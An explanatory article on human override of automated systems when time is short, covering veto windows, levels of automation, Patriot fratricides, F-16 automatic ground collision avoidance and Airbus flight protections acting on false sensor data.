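# Human override of automated systems when there is little time to intervene

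## What an override is and how to count the time for it

A person overrides an automated system by stopping, replacing or reversing something it is doing or is about to do. For example, a pilot might pull against the autopilot, or a driver might brake while the car is steering itself. A programmer might halt an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, before it deletes the wrong files. Designers provide override controls because nobody can foresee every situation in which a system will have to work.

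Most systems let a person override some actions and not others. A driver can switch off cruise control, but nobody can stop an airbag that has begun to inflate. Even where a control exists, the person has to use it in time. People need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide and move, and the machine then needs time to respond. The whole episode lasts less than two seconds in some systems and hours in others.

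### Four points at which a person can step in

A laptop that installs its own software updates illustrates the main kinds of override. Before the laptop restarts, a message counts down from sixty seconds, and the owner can veto the restart with a click. Once the installation is running, the owner can interrupt it by holding down the power button. The owner can also disable the function by turning off automatic updates. If the update finishes and the printer no longer works, the owner can reverse the update by going back to the old version.

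A veto is usually the least disruptive kind of override, because the action has not started yet, but it has the earliest deadline. Designers often set that deadline with a veto window, a fixed period in which a person can forbid an action that the system will otherwise carry out.

Interruption can come later, and it can do damage of its own. A laptop that loses power halfway through an update may not start at all, which is worse than having either the old software or the new. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, warned more generally that a person supervising automation may make the system unstable by stepping in, and is not guaranteed to step in soon enough.

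Disabling a function stops all its later actions, including the ones the person would have wanted. For example, someone who turns off software updates to protect an afternoon's work also misses next month's security fix. Engineers use the term "bypass" for deliberately disabling a protection, for instance to test or start a machine. The obvious risk is that nobody switches the protection back on.

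Reversal often leaves the most time, sometimes days, but it needs an action that somebody can undo. Nobody can reverse a missile strike.

Miller also distinguishes override from approval. A machine that needs approval must wait until a person agrees, while one subject to override proceeds, perhaps after an agreed waiting period, until a person steps in. Both can look the same on a screen, with a proposed action and a button, but if the person has fallen asleep, the first machine does nothing and the second goes ahead. Which is safer depends on the job. A file-deleting program should probably wait for approval, but an emergency brake that did so would be nearly useless.

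### Hard and soft protections

An automatic protection is a function that acts by itself to keep a system within safe limits. It is a hard protection if the operator's normal controls cannot overrule it, and a soft protection if it warns or resists but yields to a deliberate input.

Speed control in cars can be a hard or a soft protection. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) surveys driving automation, including systems that limit engine power so that the car cannot exceed a safe or permitted speed. If such a limiter allows no exception, it is a hard protection, because the car will go no faster even if the driver presses the pedal to the floor. The survey also mentions the haptic accelerator pedal, which communicates with the driver through forces on the foot. A pedal that stiffens as the car approaches the limit is a soft protection,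 because a driver who needs to finish overtaking can push through the resistance.

"Hard" refers only to the normal controls. A mechanic can still pull the limiter's fuse, and the operators of larger machines can often cut power to the computer that enforces a limit. Doing this takes longer, and the operator has to know that it is possible.

The argument for a hard protection is strongest when the operator may be mistaken, panicking or unconscious, or when the danger develops faster than anyone can react. The argument against it is that when a sensor falsely indicates a danger, a soft protection is a nuisance, but a hard one forces the wrong action on an operator who may know better.

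### Levels of automation

Researchers have tried to put all these arrangements on a single scale. The best-known attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale has ten levels. In the shorter wording that Sheridan published in 1992, which Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces, they run roughly as follows:

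1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer presents a full set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
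9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. The computer chooses and acts with no regard to the person.

At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the machine carries it out. A level 5 machine may run the same software and display the same suggestion, and the only difference is that it won't act if the person stays silent. From level 7 upwards, the person learns of an action only after the fact, if at all, so they can't veto it and have to disable the function or reverse what it did.

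A single level of automation for a whole machine doesn't show how automation varies between its functions. In a 2000 paper that Inagaki summarises, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore gave separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A radar set automates gathering information, and a laptop that estimates its remaining battery life automates analysis. A photocopier that sorts and staples automates action, after a person has made the decision.

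Inagaki's example of automated decision-making is the collision avoidance system in airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, the system selects a manoeuvre and a voice calls "climb, climb, climb". Pilots should begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, though they may disregard the call if they are certain it is wrong. The system cannot move the aircraft itself, so Inagaki places it at level 4.

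Automating the earliest function, gathering information, can use up a person's time before they know that anything has happened. Inagaki describes airliners in which the engine fire bell is silenced during take-off once the aircraft passes the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. The bell stays silent until the aircraft reaches a height such as 400 feet or a period such as 25 seconds has passed. Designers delay the alarm because a flood of alarms at a critical moment is also dangerous, but the crew cannot respond to the fire until they know about it.

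Researchers disagree about how well levels of automation predict the performance of the people who work with them. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, defended the levels in a position paper, and the replies appeared in the same journal issue. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the levels predict human performance poorly in complex work. A meta-analysis of 18 studies had supported such predictions, but they pointed out that only four of the studies had tested anyone other than students. They added their own experiment to those four, using licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator.

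The listed rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between the degree of automation and people's performance on the main task in routine operation was zero in three of the five studies, −0.816 in a fourth and 1 in the fifth. Only one study, with air traffic controllers, had a listed correlation for performance after people returned to manual work, the situation closest to an override. That correlation was also zero.

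According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that individual experiments conflict and that researchers should work on more realistic problems. Kaber still defends levels of automation on practical grounds, because they are convenient, human-factors research has given designers nothing better, and the car industry has adopted its own six-level scale. Kaber adds that finer-grained models might predict more. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt all of this. They answer that a model that predicts badly is not convenient, and that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep it. The car industry's scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance. They also cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had adopted a rigid hierarchy of levels for their cockpits and then abandoned it because pilots combine the autopilot's features in ways that don't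 fit one.

Five studies with mixed results are thin evidence, and Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method behind the correlations. They give good reason not to use the scale to predict a person's chance of success, though they have not shown that the level makes no difference. A designer who chooses level 6 gives someone the right to a veto, but whether that person can use it within the window has to be measured separately.

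### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The US Army's Patriot air defence system can work under either approval or veto. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot for over 35 years.

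Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not answer because its equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The operators had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they had slightly less than a minute and up to 50 tracks to monitor.

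Nobody stopped the launch against the Tornado. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The operators could not see the wider air picture because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the officer in charge of firing had only the system's recommendation to rely on. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

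It is uncertain whether "veto" is the right word here. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval. Hawley traces the accident to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. On either account, the operators could have prevented the shot, but very little would have prompted them to do so. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats Patriot as a case of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in which people followed a wrong direction from the machine.

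The Army next tried a form of disabling. Hawley recounts that commanders put the launchers on standby so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Then interference between radars produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board later recommended a reprimand because the officer had not done so. Hawley considered that judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F-18.

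### The timing condition

Three quantities determine whether an override can arrive in time. The time available, T, runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment after which no action can prevent the harm. The response time, R, is what the person takes to notice, understand, decide and act. The system lag, L, is the delay between the human action and its effect: brakes need time to slow a train, and a valve needs time to close. The override can work only if

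R + L < T

T and L are often fairly predictable, but R is not, because one person may respond in two seconds while another, or the same person on a worse day, takes ten. As far as time is concerned, the reliability of the override is therefore the probability that R is less than T − L.

As an invented example, suppose that the median response time is 4 seconds and the system lag is always 2 seconds. Suppose also that response times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a spread, sigma, of 0.6. This shape is convenient for reaction times because it excludes negative times and has a long tail of slow responses. About two thirds of responses then take between 2.2 and 7.3 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 10.7 seconds.

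With median m, the probability of success is

P = Φ( ln((T − L) / m) / sigma )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With 10 seconds available, 8 remain for the person. The logarithm of 8/4 is 0.693, division by 0.6 gives 1.155, and 88% of the bell curve lies below that.

| Time available | Time left for the person | Chance that the override comes in time |
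|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 4 s | 50% |
| 8 s | 6 s | 75% |
| 10 s | 8 s | 88% |
| 14 s | 12 s | 97% |
| 20 s | 18 s | 99.4% |

Extending the window from 6 to 10 seconds raises the chance of success by 38 percentage points, while extending it from 10 to 14 seconds adds only 9 more. Small changes therefore matter a lot when the window is short. For example, with 6 seconds available, removing the 2-second lag would raise the chance of success from 50% to 75%.

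The mean response time is a poor guide to how much time an override needs. In this example the mean is 4.8 seconds, because the slowest responses raise it above the median. If a designer added the 2-second lag to the mean and allowed 6.8 seconds, the override would still come too late 38% of the time.

The spread of response times matters as much as the median. With 10 seconds available and the same median, a well-drilled crew with a sigma of 0.3 would succeed 99% of the time, and a more mixed group with a sigma of 0.9 only 78%. If the warning sounds 3 seconds after the first detectable sign, and the person starts to respond only then, the chance of success with 10 seconds available drops from 88% to 65%.

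Real response times have to be measured. Experimenters have timed drivers taking back control of automated cars, and the nuclear industry has plotted reactor operators' success against time.

### What the formula leaves out

An override can fail even when there is enough time for it. The Patriot crew had about a minute, which would almost always be enough under the invented response times above, but the Tornado was still lost because the operators misidentified it. Speed can also affect diagnosis, because people can respond faster by checking less, which the Army's training encouraged.

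The action may also fail. Inagaki cites the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its pilots began an escape manoeuvre as soon as the ground warning sounded, but they had earlier extended the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft, and did not retract them. Inagaki argues that retracting the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash.

Wrong diagnoses and ineffective actions both limit how reliable an override can be. If people diagnose the trouble correctly nine times in ten, and a correct diagnosis leads to an action that works nine times in ten, more time cannot raise the chance of success above 81%.

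A machine may also act again after the person has stopped it. If it repeats the action twice, the person has to stop it three times in a row. If each attempt has an 88% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding all three times is about two in three. In practice the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because someone who has understood the pattern will be quicker the next time, while someone who has not will be more confused and perhaps physically tired. The person can end the repetition by disabling the function, if they realise there is one to disable.

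### Angle of attack and stall

Several automatic protections in aircraft depend on one measurement, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the angle between the nose and the horizon. For example, an aircraft that sinks with its nose level meets the air partly from below, so its angle of attack can be large. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a critical value, around 15 degrees for many wings. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, and the wing stalls and loses lift.

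Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, which reduces the wing's angle to the oncoming air. The aircraft usually loses height as a result, so a pilot near the ground may have too little height, and therefore too little time, to recover. Airliners commonly measure the angle with small vanes on the outside of the fuselage that turn with the airflow. If a vane freezes or breaks, the flight computers can receive a large false angle while the aircraft is flying normally, and an automatic anti-stall system may then push the nose down.

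## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter jets: acting when the pilot no longer can

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working jet into the ground. A tight turn can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout. In cloud or darkness, a pilot can lose track of which way is up. The military calls such a crash controlled flight into terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force estimated that these crashes caused 75% of F-16 deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, probably because pilots who know they are in trouble can eject.

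Training and cockpit warnings had not stopped pilots from flying into the ground. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, recounts that in 2003 the US Secretary of Defense ordered fatal aircraft accidents to be halved. A safety council then concluded that training could not reduce flight into terrain any further. Unconscious pilots cannot respond to warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that false alarms erode pilots' trust, and that even an alert pilot may misread a warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the escape maneuver itself.

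### How the system works

Auto GCAS combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of terrain heights. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain. The jet's current path would be a poor predictor of a crash, because every dive points at the ground and pilots pull out of nearly all of them.

The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details* explains the calculation for an open-source civil version. The software predicts a series of points along the escape path from the aircraft's speed, bank angle, weight and other measurements. Because each predicted position may be slightly wrong, the software finds the highest ground within a circle around it on the map, then adds a safety buffer to that height. If the predicted path dips below the total, the aircraft needs to escape.

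The F-16 has only one automatic escape manoeuvre, in which it rolls to wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move together as the manoeuvre approaches. The system continues the manoeuvre until the jet is on course to clear the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

### Why it waits until the last moment

The developers ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) cites a pilot who thought that a single false "fly-up" would probably make pilots do that. The paper contrasts this with lift doors, where a false alarm matters little because people can take the stairs.

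To avoid nuisance activations, the system has to act later than an alert pilot would. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a hard recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. For each run, the developers measured how much time was left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds left.

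The earliest acceptable moment to act is therefore at 1.5 seconds, but reaching that point does not always lead to a recovery. The latest possible moment is at zero, when the aircraft would only just miss the ground.

Earlier designers had used height above the ground to define a nuisance. A simplified calculation shows why time works better. Suppose that a jet flies at a constant 800 feet per second (about 475 knots) over flat ground with its wings already level, and that the pull-up bends its path upwards at 4 g after subtracting gravity. With speed v and dive angle γ, the height lost in the pull-up is

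v² (1 − cos γ) / 4g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s before it | Earliest nuisance-free trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 75 ft | 210 ft | 285 ft |
| 30° | 665 ft | 600 ft | 1,265 ft |
| 45° | 1,455 ft | 850 ft | 2,305 ft |
| 60° | 2,485 ft | 1,040 ft | 3,525 ft |

No single trigger height would work for all these dives. A system set to act at 3,525 feet would interrupt every low-level flight, and one set to act at 285 feet would respond far too late for a jet diving at 60 degrees.

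Safety buffers use up part of the 1.5 seconds. In the VAIL Project's civil version, the buffer is a couple of hundred feet. The jet in the example would cross 200 feet in 0.3 seconds in the steepest dive and in 1.4 seconds, nearly the whole margin, in the shallowest. This is probably why F-16 pilots can choose between two settings. According to Hobbs and colleagues, "norm" has adequate buffers for most flying, while "min" shrinks them for low-level flight and gives less protection.

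### What the pilot can override

Besides choosing the setting, the pilot can switch Auto GCAS off or interrupt a recovery, so the system is a soft protection, meaning one the pilot can override. A pilot who is disoriented but conscious can also start a recovery manually.

During earlier tests on an experimental F-16, there was disagreement over how much authority to leave the pilot. The test team first let the pilot override the automatic recovery at any time, because pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft. *F-16 Reference*, a website about the jet, cites Mark Skoog, later NASA's project manager for the system, as saying they changed their minds because even a slight override in the wrong direction could push the jet below its minimum height. He said a 0.3-second override during a hard pull-up made it lose hundreds of feet.

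Hobbs and colleagues include the pilot's ability to interrupt a recovery among the "do no harm" requirements for Auto GCAS. This makes sense if the recovery is a mistake, but if the jet does need to recover, interrupting it for a fraction of a second can use up the margin needed to avoid the ground.

### When the data are doubtful

When position or terrain height is slightly uncertain, Auto GCAS uses a larger buffer and starts the recovery a little earlier. A failure in a supporting subsystem blocks the recovery altogether. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed inertial navigation system, which works out the aircraft's position and orientation from its movements. If Auto GCAS acted on a false orientation from this system, it might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate monitors therefore check the subsystems, and the protection returns once the failure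 has cleared.

The system also stays inactive during landing and air-to-air refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, and when its angle of attack is too high. A wing already near the stall cannot supply the extra lift needed for a hard pull-up.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that, under this ranking, the software does nothing unless it can establish that acting would make the flight safer. This is fail-safe only in a limited sense, because a fault leaves the jet flying but unprotected, and nothing else will pull it up if the pilot is unconscious at that moment.

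### The save of 5 May 2016

An allied student pilot was training over Arizona with an instructor in a second F-16. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, and the jet went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that it fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds.

The events are reported by altitude, so the rough times below assume a steady descent of 900 feet per second. The dive probably sped up, so the real intervals before the recovery were likely a little shorter.

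| Altitude | Event | Time relative to the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 ft | The jet is diving with its pilot unconscious | 9 s before |
| 12,500 ft | The instructor radios "two recover" ("two" is the student) | 4 s before |
| 11,000 ft | A cockpit voice has just warned "altitude, altitude", and the instructor calls again | 2 s before |
| 9,000 ft | The instructor shouts a third time as Auto GCAS takes over | 0 s |
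| 8,000 ft | The cockpit voice changes to "pull up" | 1 s after |

The jet rolled upright and pulled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger about four seconds before the automatic recovery, which was soon enough, but the only override available to the instructor was a radio call. It failed because the pilot, the only person at the jet's controls, was unconscious.

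### Tests, saves and remaining crashes

One phase of flight testing ended in 2010, but production tests were still to come. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports 103 flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, while Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000, perhaps because it covers more of the project. Engineers later adjusted the path predictions and buffers to prevent more crashes and make nuisance activations less likely.

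The evidence on nuisance activations comes mainly from pilots' accounts. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. They also liked that the escape manoeuvre matched their training. Fifteen interviews cannot establish how often nuisance activations occur, and test pilots may be more tolerant of them than squadron pilots at war.

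The latest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, is 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by Auto GCAS, with the most recent save in July 2020. More than 600 US F-16s carried the system at about that time, according to Defence Blog. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would also start fitting it to two carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler.

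Auto GCAS could not prevent some crashes because the jets did not have it. In 2001, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their F-16 flew into the ground. The commander of George's old squadron later told Air Force Reserve Command that an automatic recovery could have saved them. Skoog's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* reports that, by 2009, five people had died in seven preventable accidents since that project began.

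Other crashes happen for reasons that pulling up cannot fix. In *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting*, Greet (2026) reported radio traffic that suggested a bird strike. If birds disabled that jet, Auto GCAS could not have kept it in the air.

The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of the kind the system was meant to stop. The VAIL Project states that F-16s had no such crash in about the first eight years after the Air Force installed the system. This claim comes from an introduction to the technology, not from accident investigations, so it is weaker evidence than the individual saves.

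Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, perhaps using the arrowheads on the display to judge how low they can go. If they did, some of the saves would be from dives they would not otherwise have risked.

### Who should have authority in the last seconds

The strongest argument for letting the system act alone is that it triggers late. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so an activation is good evidence that the pilot is unaware of the ground or unable to respond. Taking control that late interferes very little with an alert pilot's flying.

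If the system waited for the pilot's approval, it would usually act too late. Under the invented response times in the previous section, with a median of 4 seconds, a person would respond within 1.5 seconds only about 5% of the time. A fighter pilot who is already watching the ground would respond in time more often, but rarely needs the system. A veto window long enough to be useful would have to open earlier, when many pilots still intend to pull out on their own, and would create the nuisances that the developers worked to avoid.

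The objection to this reasoning is that it depends on an unusually simple danger, since the ground does not move and engineers can map it in advance. Avoiding another aircraft is more complicated because it can turn, and an experimental system for preventing mid-air collisions considers nine possible manoeuvres. The Patriot operators had to decide what an object was before they could know whether to fire.

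Avoiding the ground is harder for transport planes because they cannot climb as steeply as an F-16. Trombetta's team therefore used a Learjet flying against simulated terrain to test software that also evaluated turning escapes. The software waited until every escape path led to a collision within a safety margin, then chose the path with the most time left. Trombetta concluded that three paths could be enough if all of them included a climb.

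The argument also depends on data good enough to act on. Auto GCAS can respond to a known fault by doing nothing, which usually leaves an alert pilot in a flyable jet. It has no such defence against false data that pass its checks, and such data have caused protections on some airliners to push the nose down. Letting the machine take control in the last seconds is therefore well justified for the F-16, where the danger is simple and the checks are thorough, but the F-16's record does not justify it in machines that lack those conditions.

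## Airbus flight protections acting on false data: Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and JetBlue 1230

Auto GCAS takes control for a few seconds, when a crash is almost certain. The hard protections on Airbus airliners run throughout the flight and limit what the pilots can do with the controls. The stall protection relies on the angle-of-attack vanes.

False angle-of-attack data made this protection push the nose down in ordinary flight on Qantas 72 in 2008 and Lufthansa 1829 in 2014. JetBlue 1230 also pitched down by itself in 2025, though investigators have not established that a protection caused it. The Qantas captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The Lufthansa crew took 55 minutes to find the switch that removed the protection. The JetBlue autopilot corrected the descent within about five seconds.

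### Normal, alternate and direct law

Modern Airbus airliners are fly-by-wire, which means that computers convert the movements of the pilot's sidestick into electrical commands. No cable or rod connects the stick to most of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Some of the commands go to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. The computers convert the stick's movements according to a set of rules called a control law. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the final report on the Qantas accident by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes three control laws on the A330.

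| Control law | When it applies | Protections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary flight | Limits on angle of attack, load on the airframe, pitch, bank and high speed |
| Alternate | After certain failures | No angle-of-attack limit; some other protections remain in a modified form |
| Direct | After further failures | None; the surfaces move in proportion to the stick |

In normal law, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the largest angle of attack that the software permits, and the aircraft should not stall. The computers change to alternate law when failures prevent them from providing all the protections reliably. A stall warning still sounds in alternate law, but the pilot can keep pulling back and stall the aircraft.

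Pilots can also force this change by using buttons on the overhead panel to switch off the air data units, which supply the computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. With too few units left, the computers drop to alternate law and the anti-stall protection stops. A crew can use this bypass only if they know that the protection is the problem and which units to switch off.

### The case for hard limits and the case for soft ones

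Airbus's reasoning starts from emergencies in which a pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance. If a ground warning sounds in cloud, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick fully back without thinking about the stall, and the computers will hold the aircraft near the angle of attack that gives the most lift. Without that protection, the pilot has to pull hard enough to clear the mountain but not hard enough to stall, and a frightened pilot may pull too little or too much. The load limit similarly lets the pilot pull sharply without the risk of bending the wings, because it caps the load at about 2.5 g, which airliner structures are normally designed to withstand.

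Boeing chose soft protections for its fly-by-wire 777 and 787. When a 777 banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards level, and as the aircraft nears a stall, the control column becomes harder to pull. A pilot who keeps turning the wheel or pulling the column can still go past the limit, because Boeing wanted the pilot to have the final say.

Supporters of soft limits often cite China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its pilots recovered by pulling about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. An Airbus in normal law would not have allowed that pull, but its bank limit might have prevented the dive.

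A hard limit is worthwhile if it prevents more harm from pilots' mistakes than it causes when its data are false. The dispute is partly about this comparison, which nobody has the numbers to make. Investigators can count false activations, which people notice, but they cannot easily count the stalls that a limit prevented, because those flights usually land normally. Airbus told the ATSB that its newer, more complex aircraft have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. That is weak evidence for hard limits in particular, because engines, navigation and training also improved.

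### How two short spikes defeated the Qantas algorithm

The A330 has three angle-of-attack vanes, one on the left side of the fuselage and two on the right. Each sends its reading to a separate air data unit. The flight control computers compared the three values 25 times a second. If one value stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.

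For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which one faulty unit cannot make badly wrong. For angle of attack, Airbus had them use the average of vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, because both vanes on the right can be wrong in the same direction when an aircraft flies slightly sideways, which makes the middle value wrong too.

One bad reading can distort an average, so Airbus added two safeguards. The first limited how fast the average could change. The second applied when vane 1 or vane 2 differed too much from the middle value. The computers then ignored both vanes and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds, the longest Airbus thought an aircraft could safely fly on an old value while manoeuvring. After that, the computers took one new average without comparing the vanes or limiting the change.

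A single spike did no harm, because it had gone by the time the computers took the fresh average. A reading that stayed wrong did no harm either, because the computers rejected its unit after one second. The flaw appeared only if a short spike started the 1.2-second period and another spike was present when the period ended. Airbus reproduced Qantas 72's first pitch-down by simulating this pattern:

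| Time from the first spike | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Value used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Large spike | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Starts to fall slowly from 26° |
| About 3 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Low enough for the nose-down command to end |

The average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26 degrees, far above any angle at which an airliner cruises. In response, the anti-stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6. The second spike lasted about 0.4 seconds, but the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to suppress spikes, let the average fall only gradually, so the command continued for about 1.8 seconds.

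A larger error might have done less damage, because the computers would have switched to alternate law and dropped the anti-stall protection if the average had exceeded 30 degrees. With vane 2 at 2.3 degrees, the spike would have had to exceed 57.7 degrees for that to happen.

Airbus had introduced the flaw while fixing another. Its first algorithm for the A330 and the related A340 came from the smaller A320. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, both vanes on the right temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct vane on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second period.

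The company's safety assessment listed the danger of a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew". The engineers identified only one cause, two air data units sending false values at the same time, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They also considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the algorithm could handle them.

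### What the Qantas crew could do

Qantas 72 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. The times below count from the first pitch-down.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 min 1 s before | Air data unit 1 starts sending spikes |
| 1 min 59 s before | The autopilot disconnects and the captain takes over |
| 0 | The nose drops and the captain immediately pulls back |
| About 2 s after | The aircraft starts to respond, having lost about 150 ft |
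| 23 s after | The descent ends after a loss of 690 ft |
| 2 min 41 s after | The nose drops again, and the aircraft loses 400 ft in 15 s |
| 2 min 44 s after | The computers change to alternate law |
| About 50 min after | The aircraft lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The time the crew of Qantas 72 had to intervene depends on what counts as the first detectable sign. Two minutes passed between the first false data and the first pitch-down, and the captain used them sensibly, by flying on the other instruments and calling the first officer back from a rest break. But the crew were receiving stall and overspeed warnings together, along with a stream of other messages. None of these indicated a problem with the flight controls, so the crew had no good reason to expect the aircraft to dive.

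Once the nose dropped, there was almost no time to intervene. The flight recorder measured a peak of −0.8 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity, so the cabin was accelerating downwards faster than a loose object would fall. At that acceleration, a person with a metre of space overhead would hit the ceiling in about half a second. The force took a moment to build up, so the real time was probably a little longer, but still much shorter than the 1.8 seconds in which the stick had no effect.

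The two pitch-downs injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members. Twelve of the injured were seriously hurt. The first pitch-down caused most of the injuries. Of the people known to have been seated, 31% of those wearing seat belts were hurt, compared with 93% of those who were not. The ATSB could establish posture and belt use for only 176 people. Injured passengers may have been more likely to reply to its questionnaire, so both percentages could be too high.

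The captain's pull on the stick helped limit the loss of height but could not prevent the second pitch-down. Airbus's simulation suggests that the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds during this second event. By then the crew had been working through the messages and had reset one of the flight control computers, as the display instructed.

The computers' own checks finally removed the anti-stall protection, without action by the crew. Each computer makes its calculations in two separate channels, which sample the data at slightly different moments. During the spikes the two results disagreed, and each disagreement disabled some of that computer's functions. After the second pitch-down, none of the computers could run normal law. The function that counters pitching up was still available in alternate law, so a smaller pitch-down remained possible in principle.

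The crew never found the source of the false warnings. They thought the aircraft was in direct law because the automatic trim had stopped. Maintenance staff in Sydney noticed that air data unit 1 was common to the fault messages, but recommended no action at first. They later suggested that the crew could switch off one of the flight control computers. The crew did so about 12 minutes before landing, but the false warnings continued.

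### How rare the failure was, and the redesign

By 2009, A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with no other pitch-down of this kind, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million flight hours. European certification guidance classed the event as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic", and allowed events of that class at a rate of up to 10 per 100 million hours. The ATSB concluded that the design met this requirement.

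A single event gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If such events happen at random, the 95% interval for one event in 28 million hours runs from about one in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The higher rate is twice what the guidance allowed. Airbus also set a stricter target of less than one event in a billion hours. At one in a billion, the chance of seeing at least one event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%, so the design probably missed Airbus's target.

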